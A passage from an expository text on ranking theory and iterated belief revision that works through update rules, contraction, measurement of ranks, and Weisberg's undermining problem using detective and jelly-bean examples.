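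There are better reasons for giving the last report priority. It may already take the earlier one into account, as when a senior officer reads the whole file and gives a verdict on Beth. That verdict should replace the detective's opinion about Beth, not be added to it. The facts may also have changed. If one informant saw the necklace in Adam's flat on Monday and another saw it in a shop on Tuesday, both may be right, and the later sighting is the better guide to where it is now. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, point out that the AGM tradition deals with evidence about an unchanging world, and that researchers have treated reports of change separately since the 1980s.

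Dubois and Prade draw a related distinction between combining sources, which treats them all alike, and updating, which gives new information priority over old. They class Jeffrey's and Spohn's rules as updating, and take both to reflect the idea that earlier knowledge is more or less obsolete once new information arrives.

Dubois and Prade find this priority too drastic when the new information is only a weaker version of what the person already knows. Suppose the detective, who believes "Adam" with firmness 2, receives a report for "Adam" with the number 1. Their own rule for possibility theory, translated into ranks, leaves her beliefs unchanged.

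| Treatment of the report | Adam | Beth | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result-oriented rule, firmness 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Evidence-oriented rule, value 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The first row is right when the report is a verdict that the case against Adam, on reconsideration, is weaker than she had thought. The second is right when the report reminds her of something she has already taken into account, and the third when it comes from a new witness against Adam.

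### Translating between the rules

A report with value z changes the two-sided rank of A by exactly z:

τ′(A) = τ(A) + z.

If τ(A) + z is positive, the update is the same as a result-oriented update on A with firmness τ(A) + z. If τ(A) + z is negative, it is the same as one on not-A with firmness −(τ(A) + z). Conversely, a result-oriented update on A with firmness n corresponds to z = n − τ(A), where a negative z counts as evidence for not-A.

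For example, "not Adam" has a two-sided rank of −2 at the start, so a value of 3 gives it a firmness of 1, and a firmness of 3 requires a value of 5. Any single update of either kind can be written as one of the other kind, provided the ranks are finite. Rienstra uses this conversion in RankPL, where the evidence-oriented update looks up the current ranks of the condition and its negation, calculates the required firmness, and applies a result-oriented update. But when a series of reports has fixed values, the corresponding firmnesses change with the person's beliefs.

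So the choice between the rules depends on which number stays the same from case to case. This is clearest when the detective hears "not Adam" twice, with the number 3 each time:

| Rule | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Result-oriented | 3, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 3 |
| Evidence-oriented | 1, 0, 3 | 4, 0, 3 |

The result-oriented rule ignores the repetition, which is correct if the same neighbour is repeating himself but loses evidence if a second neighbour saw the thief from another window. The evidence-oriented rule handles the second neighbour's report correctly, but it lets a single neighbour make the belief as firm as he likes by repeating himself.

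Many cases lie in between, such as when two neighbours stood at the same dark window and discussed the matter afterwards. The ranking form of Bayes' rule gives the correct value for the second report if its ranks are conditional on the first. A second report that only repeats the first has the value 0, as with Anna's blood tests when the errors had a lasting cause. Neither rule identifies such a connection, so the detective has to account for it when choosing the numbers.

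The program for Rienstra's robot gives each distance reading a value of 1. It recovers from the distorted reading because the robot keeps moving and the other readings outweigh the error. If the robot stood still beside the obstacle, the sensor would repeat the error, and the program would count each repetition as new evidence.

### Hunter's parallel revision

Addition also lets a computer process several pieces of evidence at once. Hunter arranges variables in a network like a probabilistic Bayesian network, with no more than one path between any two variables. Each node stores ranks for a variable and the variables that directly influence it. When evidence arrives, a node passes on only the changes in its ranks. The receiving node adds up the changes it receives and only then shifts all its ranks so that the lowest is 0, so the changes can arrive in any order.

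This works directly for certain evidence. For uncertain evidence, Hunter adds an artificial variable for each report and chooses its ranks so that becoming certain of that report alone would produce the intended firmness. In the detective's case, the neighbour's report adds 5 to Adam's rank, which alone would bring "not Adam" to firmness 3. The postman's report adds 2 to Beth's rank, which alone would bring "not Beth" to firmness 4. Together, the reports give ranks of 5, 4 and 5, which become 1, 0 and 1 after the shift.

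Neither claim now has the firmness that its report would have given it alone. Hunter warns of this and says the method suits separate sources whose information one wants to combine. It does not suit a single source that dictates how firmly the person should believe several things at the end. If a trusted superior told the detective to believe "not Adam" with firmness 3 and also "not Beth" with firmness 4, only the ranks 3, 4, 0 would do. (She would also get there by applying the two result-oriented updates in turn until nothing changed.)

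| Meaning of the numbers 3 and 4 | Adam | Beth | Carl | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strong each report is | 0 | 3 | 2 | Adam |
| How firm each claim would be after its report alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | Beth |
| How firm both claims must be at the end | 3 | 4 | 0 | Carl |

The same two numbers can therefore point to any of the three suspects. We have to ask what a witness's number measures before asking which rule is correct.

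### Reports that come without a number

In much of the literature on belief revision, the input is only a proposition, so the revision operator determines how much a report counts. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl illustrated their axioms for repeated revision with a simple operator on ranks. It shifts the possibilities that fit the report down until the lowest is at 0, and moves all the others up by 1.

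When the detective hears "not Adam", her ranks for Adam, Beth and Carl change from 0, 2, 5 to 1, 0, 3. If she hears it again, only Adam's rank changes, rising to 2. Each further report also adds 1 to his rank, so the number of reports can affect whom she suspects later. If Beth then turned out to have been abroad, the detective would suspect Adam after one or two reports, be undecided between Adam and Carl after three, and suspect Carl after four.

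A result-oriented rule that always used firmness 1 could instead weaken a belief, which is how it breaks two of Darwiche and Pearl's axioms. If the detective's ranks were 3, 0, 3, another report of "not Adam" would lower Adam's rank to 1, making him more plausible than Carl.

Jin and Thielscher think the axioms are still too weak. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees a strange animal, takes it for a bird and then notices that it is red. An expert then says that it is not a bird. The observer should surely still believe that it is red. Natural revision, which moves only the best possibilities to the top, satisfies all four axioms but makes her give up this belief. Jin and Thielscher therefore add an axiom of independence. If a possibility that fits the news was at least as plausible as one that does not, it must become strictly more plausible than the other. Darwiche and Pearl's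 operator satisfies this axiom and preserves the belief that the animal is red.

Their own operator, reinforcement revision, replaces the fixed 1 with a number m for each report. They recommend it when several independent sources provide information, because repeated support for a proposition adds up. But the result still depends on the order of the reports when they conflict. If m is 3 for the neighbour and 4 for the postman, the detective ends at 0, 4, 0 if the neighbour speaks first and at 3, 1, 0 if the postman does. This is because the operator requires her to believe each report when she hears it, so it must give a surprising report extra weight.

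### The family of c-revisions

In 2025 Kern-Isberner, Hahn and colleagues, in *Strategic Principles for Revising Ranking Functions*, compared such operators within a wider family, the c-revisions. Kern-Isberner had introduced these earlier for revising by several propositions or conditionals at once. For a single proposition A, a c-revision has the form

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A) if w is in A,

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A) + η if it is not.

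The number η (eta), called the impact factor, must not be negative and must be greater than κ(A) − κ(not-A), which ensures that the person ends up believing A. A c-revision is therefore an evidence-oriented update with value η, as long as the value is high enough to convince her. The operators differ only in how they choose η. Here they are for "not Adam", with the ranks of Adam, Beth and Carl in that order:

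| Operator | First η | After one report | After the same report again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible η | 3 | 1, 0, 3 | 1, 0, 3 |
| Darwiche and Pearl | 3 | 1, 0, 3 | 2, 0, 3 |
| Result-oriented, firmness 3 | 5 | 3, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 3 |
| Lexicographic revision | 6 | 4, 0, 3 | 9, 0, 3 |
| Plain conditioning | infinite | –, 0, 3 | –, 0, 3 |

The repair, lexicographic revision, makes every possibility that fits the new evidence more plausible than every one that doesn't. Kern-Isberner and colleagues do this with ranks by setting η one higher than the highest rank in use.

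Kern-Isberner and colleagues then ask how a person's choices of η for different starting ranks and different news should be related. One candidate principle is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which comes from the theory of voting. Applied to ranks, it requires that the distance between two possibilities after a revision depend only on their distance before and on which of them fit the news. It exempts the most plausible possibilities that fit. They prove that the only c-revisions to satisfy this principle across all starting ranks are those with an infinite η, which is plain conditioning. If the principle only has to hold for different news from the same starting ranks, η must be the same for every proposition and higher than the highest rank, which gives a form of lexicographic revision.

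They regard these results as too strict and propose another principle, the equality of relative impact, which takes earlier ranks into account. A c-revision satisfies it exactly when

η = κ(A) − κ(not-A) + c

for some constant c of at least 1. Putting this η into the formula for c-revisions leaves not-A at rank c. The new principle therefore amounts to a result-oriented rule that accepts all news with the same firmness. It excludes Darwiche and Pearl's operator, since there the final firmness grows with each repetition.

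If the person already believes A more firmly than c, the formula makes η negative, which the definition of a c-revision forbids. For example, with c at 1 and the detective's ranks at 3, 0, 3, hearing "not Adam" again would need an η of −2. No finite c avoids this for every starting point, since ranks can be arbitrarily high. So either the principle applies only to news that the person does not already believe more firmly than c, or repeated confirmation can weaken a belief. The second option has the same problem as a fixed firmness of 1.

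### Whether the rules find the truth

Principles of this kind set requirements that a revision must meet. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, objects that they neglect what a revision can do, such as which belief states it can reach. Darwiche and Pearl's operator, for instance, always leaves the person believing the latest news, so it can never bring the detective to a state in which she has no opinion about the three suspects. Under Shenoy's rule, a value of 5 against Adam and 3 against Beth brings her to that state by putting all three at 0.

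In the 1990s, the philosopher Kevin Kelly asked a more basic question, whether the proposed rules are good at finding true beliefs, and was astounded that nobody had asked it before. Baltag and Smets (2011) describe Kelly's setting as the problem of learning the future of an infinite sequence. Kelly (1998) analysed the methods of Spohn, Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, and others, and found that their learning power "depends sharply on details of the methods". Some methods that allow only very small changes lead to what Kelly calls inductive amnesia, in which an agent can predict the future only if it cannot remember the past.

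For example, the detective watches a shop that is either open or closed each morning. She expects each day to be like the one before, so each change surprises her to degree 1. The shop is open on Monday and closed on Tuesday. The table uses the result-oriented rule.

| Monday, Tuesday | Before | After both days, firmness 1 | After both days, firmness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, open | 0 | 1 | 2 |
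| Open, closed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed, closed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Closed, open | 1 | 3 | 5 |

With firmness 1, the detective no longer knows whether the shop was open on Monday. Her memory of Monday was only as firm as her expectation that nothing would change, so the surprise on Tuesday cancelled it. If she didn't find changes surprising at all, she would keep the memory but have no expectation about the next day. With firmness 2, she both remembers and predicts, however long she watches and however often the shop changes, because misremembering any stretch of days always adds more ranks than it removes by reducing the number of changes.

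The other operators also differ on what she believes about Monday once she has seen the closed shop on Tuesday:

| Operator | Belief about Monday |
|---|---|
| Natural revision | The shop was closed |
| Darwiche and Pearl's, with steps of 1 | No opinion |
| Reinforcement revision, with m at 2 | The shop was open |
| Lexicographic revision | The shop was open |
| Plain conditioning | The shop was open |

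Natural revision does worst. It changes her ordering as little as possible and so leads her to believe that the shop was closed all along. A firmness of 2 works here because a change is surprising to degree 1. If changes surprised her more, she would have to accept her observations more firmly. This at least partly answers the question of how firmly to accept a report. If she wants to remember it, she should accept it more firmly than she holds the expectations that later events may upset.

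High firmness is risky too, because it makes false reports hard to correct. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets show in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* that plain conditioning and lexicographic revision can each learn everything that is learnable in principle, but only if the observations include all the true data and nothing false. Their result also requires starting orderings that allow an endless sequence of ever more plausible possibilities. Ranking functions do not allow this, because a set of whole numbers always has a lowest member.

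## Giving up a belief, and where the numbers come from

Every update so far has subtracted one rank from another, which makes sense only if the distances between ranks mean something. An ordering of possibilities is easy to understand, but nobody can find numbers such as 0, 2 and 5 by introspection. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, asks how two ranking functions differ if they order everything alike but use different numbers. He thinks that appealing to vague feelings about how strong a belief is would be a poor answer. His own answer starts from contraction, the giving up of a belief.

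### Giving up "Adam did it"

The detective goes back to her original ranks of 0 for Adam, 2 for Beth and 5 for Carl. Her whole case against Adam rests on a glove that turns out not to be his. This doesn't show that he is innocent, so she should stop believing that he did it without coming to believe that he didn't.

She updates on "Adam did it" with firmness 0. As before, this lowers Beth's and Carl's ranks by 2, but now nothing is added back, so the ranks become 0, 0, 3. She now has no opinion on whether the thief was Adam or Beth, and she still believes that it wasn't Carl.

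Giving up "Beth is innocent" would also leave the detective undecided between Adam and Beth, but with ranks of 0, 0, 5. Only Beth's rank would change, because the belief is false only if Beth is guilty. If the detective gives up something she doesn't believe, her ranks don't change.

Contraction is related to revision by a principle that Huber calls the Harper identity: the beliefs that survive a contraction are those the person held before and would also hold after revising by the negation of the belief given up. The detective believed that Adam did it, and she would believe that Beth did it if she learned that Adam didn't. Both states include the belief that the thief was Adam or Beth, so that belief survives. Under the axiom of Recovery, readopting the abandoned belief restores everything lost with it. If the glove proves to be Adam's after all, an update on "Adam did it" with firmness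 2 returns her ranks to 0, 2, 5.

Contraction also differs from the other updates in that it requires no number for how firmly a proposition is accepted. The detective needs such a number to revise by "not Adam", and different numbers lead to different ranks. But her original ranks completely determine what she will believe after giving up "Adam did it", or after any series of contractions. Spohn measures the ranks by working back from those beliefs.

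### Two contractions that reveal a distance

A single contraction shows only the order of the ranks. If the detective gives up "Beth and Carl are both innocent", she stops believing that Beth is innocent but still believes that Carl is. This shows that she had disbelieved "Beth did it" less firmly than "Carl did it".

Suppose the detective gives a fourth suspect, Dan, rank 6. Her partner agrees with her about the other three but gives Dan rank 8. They have the same beliefs and the same ordering of suspects. Both then give up "Carl and Dan are both innocent", and after that "Beth and Dan are both innocent".

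| | Adam | Beth | Carl | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective, at first | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| After the first contraction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner, at first | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| After the first contraction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| After the second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The detective ends up believing that Beth is innocent, and her partner that Dan is. The first contraction brings Carl to 0, which leaves Dan at his original distance from Carl. The result of the second depends on whether that distance is smaller than Beth's distance from Adam. It is for the detective, so Dan reaches 0 first, but for her partner Beth's distance is smaller and Beth reaches 0 first.

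The general test takes any four propositions A, B, C and D that exclude one another and have finite ranks. The person gives up "neither A nor B", "neither C nor D", "neither A nor C" and "neither B nor D", in that order. Then

κ(A) − κ(B) ≤ κ(C) − κ(D)

holds exactly when she no longer disbelieves either A or D. In the example, A is "Beth did it", B is "Adam did it", C is "Dan did it" and D is "Carl did it". The first and last contractions have no effect here because neither investigator believes what they would be giving up.

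### From comparisons to numbers

Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, show that such comparisons determine a ranking function up to a multiplicative constant. Matthias Hild had the idea first, in an unpublished manuscript of 1997, and Spohn reached it independently in 1999. They also state the laws that a person's contractions must obey for this to work:

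| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Single contraction | Each step obeys the AGM axioms for giving up one belief |
| Strong vacuity | Giving up something she doesn't believe changes nothing, including how she would respond to later contractions |
| Restricted commutativity | If two disbelieved propositions exclude each other, she can give up the two disbeliefs in either order |
| Path independence | For two such propositions, she can also give up her disbelief in "one or the other" first, and then any disbelief that remains |
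| Order preservation | When she gives up her disbelief in C, the propositions that exclude C keep their order, and none that entails C loses ground |
| Iterability | After any series of contractions, her further contractions obey all these laws |

For example, the detective could stop disbelieving "Beth did it" and then "Carl did it", which takes her ranks from 0, 2, 5 to 0, 0, 5 and then to 0, 0, 0. She could also start with "Beth or Carl did it", which gives 0, 0, 3, and then stop disbelieving "Carl did it". Both routes end at 0, 0, 0, as path independence requires.

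Spohn regards order preservation as equivalent to Darwiche and Pearl's axioms, carried over to contraction. Restricted commutativity and path independence are the new laws. The first has to be restricted because order can matter when two beliefs support each other. Suppose Clara believes that Anna and Ben will both come, and has these ranks:

| Possibility | Before | Gives up Anna, then Ben | Gives up Ben, then Anna |
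|---|---|---|---|
| Both come | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Anna comes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Ben comes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither comes | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first order she still believes that Ben will come if Anna does, and in the second that Anna will come if Ben does. Spohn credits Sven Ove Hansson with a convincing example of this kind from 1993.

The six laws are necessary but not sufficient, because the proof also needs enough propositions to compare. With only four suspects, the detective's contractions show that Dan is closer to Carl than Beth is to Adam, but they would be the same if Dan's rank were 6.5. (Spohn allows ranks that are not whole numbers here.) The theorem therefore assumes that every proposition with a finite rank has at least six equally ranked ones that exclude one another. It also assumes "fullness", which means that a smaller distance can always be marked off from either end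 of a larger one, and it rules out distances so small that no number of them would add up to a larger one. Questions unrelated to the theft can supply the extra propositions. Combining "Beth did it" with each possible result of a die throw gives six equally ranked versions, and the number of matches that fail to light could supply intermediate steps between the suspects' ranks.

Fullness is a strong assumption. If there are only finitely many levels of disbelief, it forces them to be evenly spaced, so the ordering alone would fix the ranks, apart from the unit. The repeated contractions then add only the information that the spacing is even.

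The unit remains arbitrary, as it does for length. Ranks of 0, 4, 10 describe the detective's beliefs just as well as 0, 2, 5. It makes sense to say that she disbelieves "Carl did it" two and a half times as strongly as "Beth did it", but not that her 2 is as strong as someone else's 2. This is a problem for rules that change ranks by a fixed step, such as Darwiche and Pearl's. Starting from 0, 2, 5, it takes three reports of "not Adam" to bring Adam level with Carl, but starting from 0, 4, 10 it takes six.

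### Whether anyone could observe this

One might object that these dispositions are no easier to observe than the ranks themselves. The first contraction changes the detective's state of mind, so a tester who wants a second comparison has to restore the original state or ask hypothetical questions. If the tester asks whether she would still think Beth innocent after giving up one belief and then another, the detective can probably answer only by considering how strong her beliefs are, which is what the tester was trying to find out.

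Spohn agrees that people cannot reliably compare differences in disbelief. He thinks they are much better at judging whether one thing is a reason for another, and better still at judging what they would believe after giving up a belief. The last claim is plausible for one such contraction but less so for four in a row. He also draws a parallel with utility in economics, which became respectable as a numerical quantity after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive it from preferences. But an experimenter can offer people real gambles and watch what they choose, whereas it is much harder to make someone drop a belief without giving her evidence, which has a strength of its own.

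So the objection succeeds against the theorem as a practical procedure, but it is less effective against the theorem as an account of what the numbers mean, which matters more to Spohn. He compares the result to proofs in logic that a set of rules fits its intended meaning. The data are plain beliefs, without degrees, and anyone who accepts that a person has such dispositions and that they obey the laws has already accepted the numbers. One can still reject the laws. Spohn finds them convincing but concedes that ranking theory has shaped his intuitions. Kern-Isberner, Bock and colleagues have developed other ways of contracting a ranking function, based on a principle of preserving conditional beliefs.

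### Huber's argument from consistency

Even if the numbers are meaningful, a person might ask why she should update them by this rule. In *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, Huber (2006) offers a counterpart to the Dutch book argument for probability. The Dutch book argument shows that a person whose betting odds violate the laws of probability would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In Huber's argument, the bad result is inconsistent or incomplete beliefs instead of a loss.

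Huber starts with a simpler way of measuring disbelief. Suppose he disbelieves that Sacramento is the capital of California, and passers-by on Sunset Boulevard tell him one after another that it is. If he stops disbelieving it after exactly n of them have told him, his degree of disbelief is n. The informants have to be independent of one another and only minimally reliable. Huber admits that real people often don't respond this way, since one person's word may convince someone whom twenty sermons did not.

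Huber proves that degrees measured this way obey the laws of ranking theory exactly when all the beliefs they could lead to are consistent and closed under logic. The detective can see why by breaking the minimum rule. With Beth at rank 2 and Carl at rank 5, the rule gives "Beth or Carl did it" rank 2.

| Rank of "Beth or Carl did it" | What she hears | Her beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One informant says "Beth or Carl did it" | Beth is innocent and Carl is innocent, but not that both are |
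| 4 | Two informants say "Beth did it" | Beth and Carl are both innocent, but not that Beth is |

In each case she fails to believe something that follows from her other beliefs. The proof assumes that each informant lowers a rank by at most 1 and that anyone who vouches for a claim vouches equally for whatever follows from it.

Further theorems cover plain conditioning, the result-oriented rule and the evidence-oriented rule. Each theorem takes the new ranks of the evidence as given, so none helps to choose between the result-oriented and evidence-oriented rules. For the result-oriented rule, Huber proves that three conditions are equivalent: the person follows the rule; all her present and possible future beliefs, including those conditional on the evidence, are consistent and closed; and her new degrees form a ranking function whose ranks conditional on each cell of the evidence are the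 same as before.

Consistency alone cannot establish this. Suppose the detective accepts "not Adam" with firmness 3 but moves to 3, 0, 1 instead of 3, 0, 3. Her new ranks still form a ranking function, so her beliefs and conditional beliefs are all consistent and closed. Huber excludes such a change by further assuming that her ranks change on no partition finer than "Adam" and "not Adam". In his proof, he takes this to forbid new conditional beliefs within a cell, which is very close to assuming rigidity from the start. The update rules also require her not to change her mind about Beth and Carl when the evidence concerns only Adam. That seems reasonable, but it goes beyond requiring her beliefs and conditional beliefs to remain consistent, which is all the rules ask according to Huber's handbook chapter.

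Huber also gives a shorter version of the argument, which requires only that a person's present conditional beliefs be consistent and closed. This version assumes that conditional ranks are differences between ranks, so it cannot justify the subtraction, and Huber says that it doesn't carry over to update rules. He is also cautious about the force of the main argument. He thinks that a person is probably not at fault merely for having inconsistent beliefs, but is more likely to be at fault for having them knowingly.

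### Raidl and Spohn's argument from accuracy

Another kind of argument appeals to truth. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce argued that anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability could replace them with others that are closer to the truth however things turn out. Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy extended the idea to confidence orders, which only compare propositions as more or less credible. In their scoring, treating a truth and a falsehood as equally credible is a mistake of size 1, and finding the falsehood more credible is a mistake of size 2. A person should avoid an order if another does better in some possibility and no worse in any other.

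Ranks fail this test. The detective gives "Beth did it" and "Beth or Carl did it" the same two-sided rank, −2. Placing the second higher could never be a mistake, because the second is true whenever the first is. If Carl is the thief, placing it higher would avoid a mistake.

Raidl and Spohn (2020), in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, respond with a different score. They reward correct comparisons as well as penalizing wrong ones, and count ties as neither. They compare only orders that agree about the individual possibilities. To find the best of these, they first minimize wrong comparisons in as many possibilities as they can, then maximize correct comparisons in those possibilities, and only then consider the rest.

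Raidl and Spohn also penalize some pairs of comparisons that cannot both be correct. For example, judging "Beth or Carl" more credible than "Beth" is correct only if Carl did it, and judging it more credible than "Carl" is correct only if Beth did it. If the thief is Adam, whom the detective finds more plausible than either, neither comparison is correct. They prove that, with this adjustment and finitely many possibilities, the best orders are exactly those that come from two-sided ranks that assign infinite disbelief only to the contradiction.

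They admit that they designed the score with this theorem in mind, and do not claim it is better than Fitelson and McCarthy's, which they think is biased towards probability. They conclude that accuracy gives no basis for choosing between ranks and probabilities, because each is favoured by some plausible measure. This is a sound defence against Fitelson's criticism, but it gives no independent reason to prefer ranks.

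The argument does not support the update rule, because it concerns a person's confidence at one moment, and Raidl and Spohn set conditional belief aside. It does not support the distances between ranks either, since ranks of 0, 2, 5 and 0, 1, 2 produce the same confidence order and so get the same score. Raidl and Spohn's proof uses ranks without gaps.

### Whether an ordering is enough

Many researchers in belief revision do without the distances. They represent a state of mind by a total preorder, which arranges the possibilities in layers without numbers. An update that turns one such ordering into another can be repeated indefinitely, so repeated updating does not by itself require numbers.

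*Equivalence and Splitting Techniques for Ranking Functions in Knowledge Representation*, Hahn's 2025 overview of his research, describes how to translate between ranking functions and orderings. Any ranking function becomes an ordering if one ignores the distances between ranks. To turn an ordering into ranks, one gives each possibility the lowest rank compatible with the ordering, so that no rank is left empty. Translating an ordering into ranks and back leaves it unchanged, but translating ranks into an ordering and back removes any gaps. The detective's 0, 2, 5 becomes 0, 1, 2, because ranks 1, 3 and 4 were empty.

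The empty ranks can affect what she believes later. Suppose she accepts "not Adam" with firmness 2:

| | Adam | Beth | Carl | Suspect if Beth is then ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0, 2, 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Adam |
| From 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Carl |

The two starting points have the same ordering, but the results do not. Hahn and others call ranking functions "revision equivalent" if they still have the same ordering after revision by the same information. They show that Darwiche and Pearl's axioms are too weak to guarantee this. Under plain conditioning and lexicographic revision, the gaps do not affect the ordering. Hahn leaves open which ranks best represent an ordering for revision, and whether empty ranks are an advantage or a drawback.

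A defender of orderings can also let the evidence specify firmness by comparison instead of by number. In what Hans Rott calls two-dimensional revision, the detective would learn that "not Adam" is now at least as firm as some other claim, such as "not Carl". Huber considers the step from such comparisons to numbers small but crucial. A comparison still leaves a choice of methods, because the detective could satisfy it by believing "not Adam" more firmly or "not Carl" less firmly, whereas a numerical firmness leaves no such choice. Like Spohn, Huber also thinks orderings are too coarse to capture how one claim bears on another.

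Distances can matter even for a single update if belief requires more than the minimum firmness. Suppose the detective believes only what she holds with firmness above 2. If she starts from 0, 2, 5 and becomes certain that Adam is innocent, Carl ends up three ranks behind Beth, and she believes that Beth did it. If she starts from 0, 2, 4, Carl ends up only two ranks behind, and she has no opinion. Raidl and Rott, in *Threshold-based belief change*, show that semiorders can represent single revisions and contractions of this kind. In a semiorder, one possibility counts as more plausible than another only if it is far enough ahead. So these changes require some record of distance, though not necessarily a full set of numbers.

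The detective and her partner order the four suspects alike but respond differently to the same two contractions. With only an ordering, a fixed rule has to determine where Dan goes once Carl has joined Adam at the top. If the rule leaves Dan below Beth, everyone with that ordering must end up like the partner, believing that Dan is innocent. Anyone who thinks the detective's response is just as reasonable has to add something to the ordering that distinguishes her from her partner.

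## A tinted lamp and evidence that is later undermined

Clara takes a jelly bean from a bowl. It looks red, and she comes to believe that it is. Then she learns that the lamp above the bowl has a red tint that makes every bean look red. This takes away her reason for thinking the bean is red without showing that it is some other colour, so she should go back to having no opinion.

Pryor (2013), in *Problems for Credulism*, calls such evidence "undermining" and contrasts it with "opposing" evidence. Suppose Ernie says that a pet called Precious is a bird, which suggests that Precious can fly. If Orna says that Precious is a dog, she opposes Ernie. If Ursula says that Ernie is only guessing, she undermines him, and she needn't have any view about Precious. The detective's neighbour undermined his own testimony when he rang to say that he had been thinking of a different evening, and the detective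 responded by deliberately restoring her old firmness. In Clara's case, conditioning on the fact about the lamp ought to be enough.

### The update that goes wrong

Before she looks, Clara gives "red" and "not red" rank 0 and "tinted" rank 3. She takes the colour and the lamp to be independent, so their ranks add. Her glance makes her believe "red" with firmness 2, and she updates by the result-oriented rule. Later she becomes certain that the lamp is tinted and updates by plain conditioning.

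| Possibility | Before | After the glance | After "tinted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, plain lamp | 0 | 0 | – |
| Not red, plain lamp | 0 | 2 | – |
| Red, tinted lamp | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Not red, tinted lamp | 3 | 5 | 2 |

After learning about the lamp, she still believes with firmness 2 that the bean is red. A different firmness would not help, because whatever number the glance produces would also stay the same. The evidence-oriented rule would not help either. "Red" starts with a two-sided rank of 0, so a glance of value 2 has exactly the same effect under that rule.

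### Why rigidity is responsible

Both rules keep the distances within "red" and within "not red", and ranks conditional on either are just such distances. If Clara comes to believe A with firmness n, then for any B

κ′(B|A) = [κ(A and B) − κ(A)] − 0 = κ(B|A),

κ′(B|not-A) = [κ(not-A and B) − κ(not-A) + n] − n = κ(B|not-A).

This rigidity was welcome in the necklace case, where the neighbour's word about Adam gave the detective no reason to change her mind about Beth and Carl. But it also preserves independence. Suppose B is independent of A, so that B has the same rank b given A as given not-A. By rigidity, both conditional ranks are still b after the update. The new rank of B is then

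κ′(B) = min{κ′(A) + b, κ′(not-A) + b} = b,

because either A or not-A has rank 0. It follows that κ′(A and B) = κ′(A) + b = κ′(A) + κ′(B), and the same reasoning covers not-A and not-B. So A and B are still independent. If Clara now learns B, the new rank of A is κ′(A and B) − κ′(B), which is κ′(A) again. With "red" for A and "tinted" for B, news about the lamp cannot affect her belief about the bean.

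Miller (2019), in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, gives the corresponding proof for probabilities, with a weighted average in place of the minimum. But undermining requires the lamp to be irrelevant to the colour before Clara looks and relevant afterwards. Favourable news causes the same problem. In *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, Miller (2016) points out that someone who thinks a bicycle is green should become surer on learning that she has taken a drug that sharpens colour vision. A rigid update rules this out too, if she considered the drug and the colour independent.

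### Weisberg's argument

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raised the problem in 2009 as an objection to Jeffrey's rule, with a jelly bean under red-tinted light as his main example. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, presents it as a conflict between four claims about Sophia, who is looking at a sock:

- Before she looks, her probability that the sock is red is 0.1.
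- The look of the sock raises this to 0.9, and she applies Jeffrey's rule to "red" and "not red".
- Before she looks, she takes the sock's colour to be independent of whether the lighting makes all socks look red.
- When she becomes certain that the lighting does this, her probability for "red" returns to 0.1.

By the proof above, the second and third claims imply that the probability stays at 0.9. Weisberg blames Jeffrey's rule. In a later paper he writes that rigidity "prevents perceptual undermining when it obviously shouldn't". He extends the argument to Dempster–Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a set of possibilities without dividing its support among them, and to ranking theory, so measuring belief in ranks instead of probabilities does not avoid the problem.

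Since Jeffrey treated rigidity as a condition for using his rule, one could say that the rule doesn't apply to Clara's glance, because the glance makes the lamp relevant to the colour. Weisberg answers that something could undermine nearly every belief based on perception, so the rule would hardly ever apply. Even the listener in Jeffrey's own example, who thinks he hears Gielgud, might learn that the machine distorts voices. This is a serious difficulty, because Jeffrey designed the rule for uncertain perception.

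### Conditioning on everything that changed

Huber keeps the rule and rejects the claim that Sophia's probability should fall. The rule requires the cells to capture everything that the experience directly changed. If Clara updates only on "red" and "not red", she acquires no belief about why she now thinks the bean is red. Her ranks are compatible with someone having told her, or with a lapse of rationality. We know from the story that she saw the bean, but her beliefs don't include this. Without that information she has no reason to think the lamp matters, so firmness 2 is the right answer.

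According to Huber, a fact can undermine what Clara learned only if the experience also affected her attitude to that fact. This can happen indirectly, if she didn't initially take the fact to be independent of the colour, or directly, in which case the cells must separate cases where the fact holds from cases where it doesn't. He concludes that Weisberg's paradox may limit where the rule applies but does not show that the rule is invalid.

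This is a good defence of the rule's consistency, but it implies that someone who updates on "red" and "not red" after an ordinary glance has nearly always described the experience wrongly, since people usually know that they have just looked at something.

### Adding how the bean looks

Adding the proposition "it looks red" is the most direct way to give Clara the missing information. In plain light, it would surprise her to degree 2 if a bean that isn't red looked red, and not at all if a red bean did. Under the tinted lamp, it would not surprise her at all if any bean looked red. She becomes certain that the bean looks red and conditions plainly on that.

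| Possibility | Before | Rank of "looks red" in that case | After "looks red" | After "tinted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, plain lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Not red, plain lamp | 0 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Red, tinted lamp | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Not red, tinted lamp | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

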